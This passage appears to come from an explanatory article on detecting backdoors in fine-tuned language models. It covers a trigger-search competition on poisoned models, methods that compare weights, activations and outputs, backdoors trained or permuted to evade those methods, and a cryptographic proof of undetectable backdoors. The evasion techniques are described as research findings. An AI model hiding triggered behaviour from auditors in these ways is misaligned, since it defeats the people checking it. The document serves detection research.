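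The Harry Potter row shows that the test can report no differences when it finds no convincing ones. It also shows that the result depends heavily on the prompts, since the same model appeared unchanged on questions about values but gave vaguer and less accurate answers about people. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare behaviours, and suggest favouring prompts on which the models differ more, which would be a form of disagreement search. Testing on new prompts would then be even more important, because a search for large differences will always return the largest it can find, whether or not it is typical.

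### Searching for planted triggers

In the 2024 competition, teams had to find the triggers in the five poisoned models. For each model, they had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made it comply with harmful requests. The vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so there are roughly 4 × 10⁶⁷ strings of 15 tokens. A reward model scored the models' answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

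Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The average scores, added up over the five models, were 12.0 with no trigger, −37.7 with the planted triggers and −33.4 with the winning team's triggers. The two best teams both used differences between the models. They guessed that training on a trigger would shift the embeddings of its tokens, which let them narrow the vocabulary before searching.

The runner-up recovered one planted trigger exactly. For the same model, the winning team found a string that shared no token with the trigger but produced more harmful answers, scoring −7.1 compared with −5.2 for the trigger.

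Finding an input that sets off a behaviour doesn't necessarily show how the behaviour got there. The winning team's string was not the trigger the attacker had planted, so a filter that blocked it would have left the real trigger working. The string does prove that the model can produce the harmful answers, which may be all a developer needs to know.

A working string might not depend on the backdoor, because searches can also find strings that get past the safety training of ordinary chatbots. On one of the five models, random strings alone lowered the average score from 2.8 to −0.5. A simple check is to try each string on the other four models, which have different triggers. A string that works on all of them is probably an ordinary jailbreak. A disagreement search could include this check by looking for strings that work on one model and fail on the others, although it could still find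 a substitute for the trigger.

### Backdoors trained to leave no trace

Later methods try to identify the hidden behaviour without finding the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that methods for reconstructing a trigger usually optimise an input towards a chosen output, so the searcher has to know or guess what the backdoor does. A disagreement search doesn't need that guess. But if a trigger works only when it is complete, the two models may agree on every incomplete version of it, and the search then has as little gradient to follow as in the flat regions described in the previous section.

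Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods that use weights, activations and outputs on the same five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. Each method produces a ranked list of words, and the researchers checked how high it placed a word that names the hidden behaviour. This test is useful for comparing methods, but a real auditor couldn't run it because they wouldn't know which word to look for.

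One model was trained to mention whales when the prompt contained a code. It did so in 94% of answers to prompts with the code and in none of the answers to prompts without it. *Diff Mining* still put "whale" at the top of its list using only ordinary text, because the training had slightly raised the word's probability there too.

The researchers then trained another version with a penalty for leaving this trace. The backdoor remained, but *Diff Mining* no longer found it. With the activation method, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 131st to 13,983rd out of about 72,600 words. A weight-based method ranked a whale word first for both versions. Across all the backdoors, with and without the penalty, the best weight-based method put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 cases.

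An attacker can also evade the methods that use weights. Reordering a network's internal units leaves its outputs unchanged but makes the two sets of weights look different everywhere. This hid the backdoor from those methods but not from methods that use activations or outputs. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion. An auditor would do better to use several methods, though an attacker might also combine evasions.

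Each backdoored model also had a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. In a version of this model trained by adjusting only a small set of added weights, the methods ranked words such as "illegal" as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The high rankings are therefore evidence that the training involved refusals, but not that a trigger switches them off. Without the control, the rankings would have looked like a successful detection of the backdoor.

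### Why finding one differing input can be infeasible

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest developer who trains a classifier for someone else can plant a backdoor that no practical search will find. Even a person who can query both the original and the altered classifier on any input has no feasible way to find one on which they differ.

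The proof uses digital signatures, which let software companies show that an update comes from them. A company signs the update with a private key, and each phone checks the signature with a public key. Anyone can run this check, but producing a signature that passes it is infeasible without the private key.

The altered classifier gives the same answers as the original unless the input carries a valid signature. Without the private key, finding an input on which the two differ therefore requires forging a signature. If forgery is infeasible, no efficient search can find such an input.

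This rules out every efficient search, as well as random guessing. If one string in 2²⁵⁶ is a valid signature, someone making a billion random guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had less than one chance in 10⁵⁰ of finding it. The two classifiers would also get practically the same score on any test set built without the private key.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Secure signature schemes exist. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but much of internet security depends on it.
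- The searcher has a realistic amount of computing power. Trying every possible input would eventually succeed, so the differing inputs are hidden but not impossible to find.
- An attacker planted the difference on purpose, using cryptography. The theorem doesn't apply to side effects of fine-tuning, or to the cruder backdoors in the experiments above.

An expert with access to the weights might recognise the part of the network that checks signatures and conclude that someone had tampered with it. Finding an input that sets off the backdoor would still be infeasible, because the weights need to contain only the public key, and a secure signature scheme resists forgery by people who have that key. A disagreement search with exact gradients through both networks would fail for the same reason.

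Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction, for certain simple networks that rely on randomly chosen features. With this construction, even someone who has all the weights and the training data cannot feasibly tell whether the network has a backdoor, given further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

Another defence doesn't require finding the planted difference. The user adds random noise to each input before passing it to the classifier, which can spoil a hidden signature. This works only if the user knows a limit on how much the attacker will alter an input, and the noise may make the classifier less accurate.
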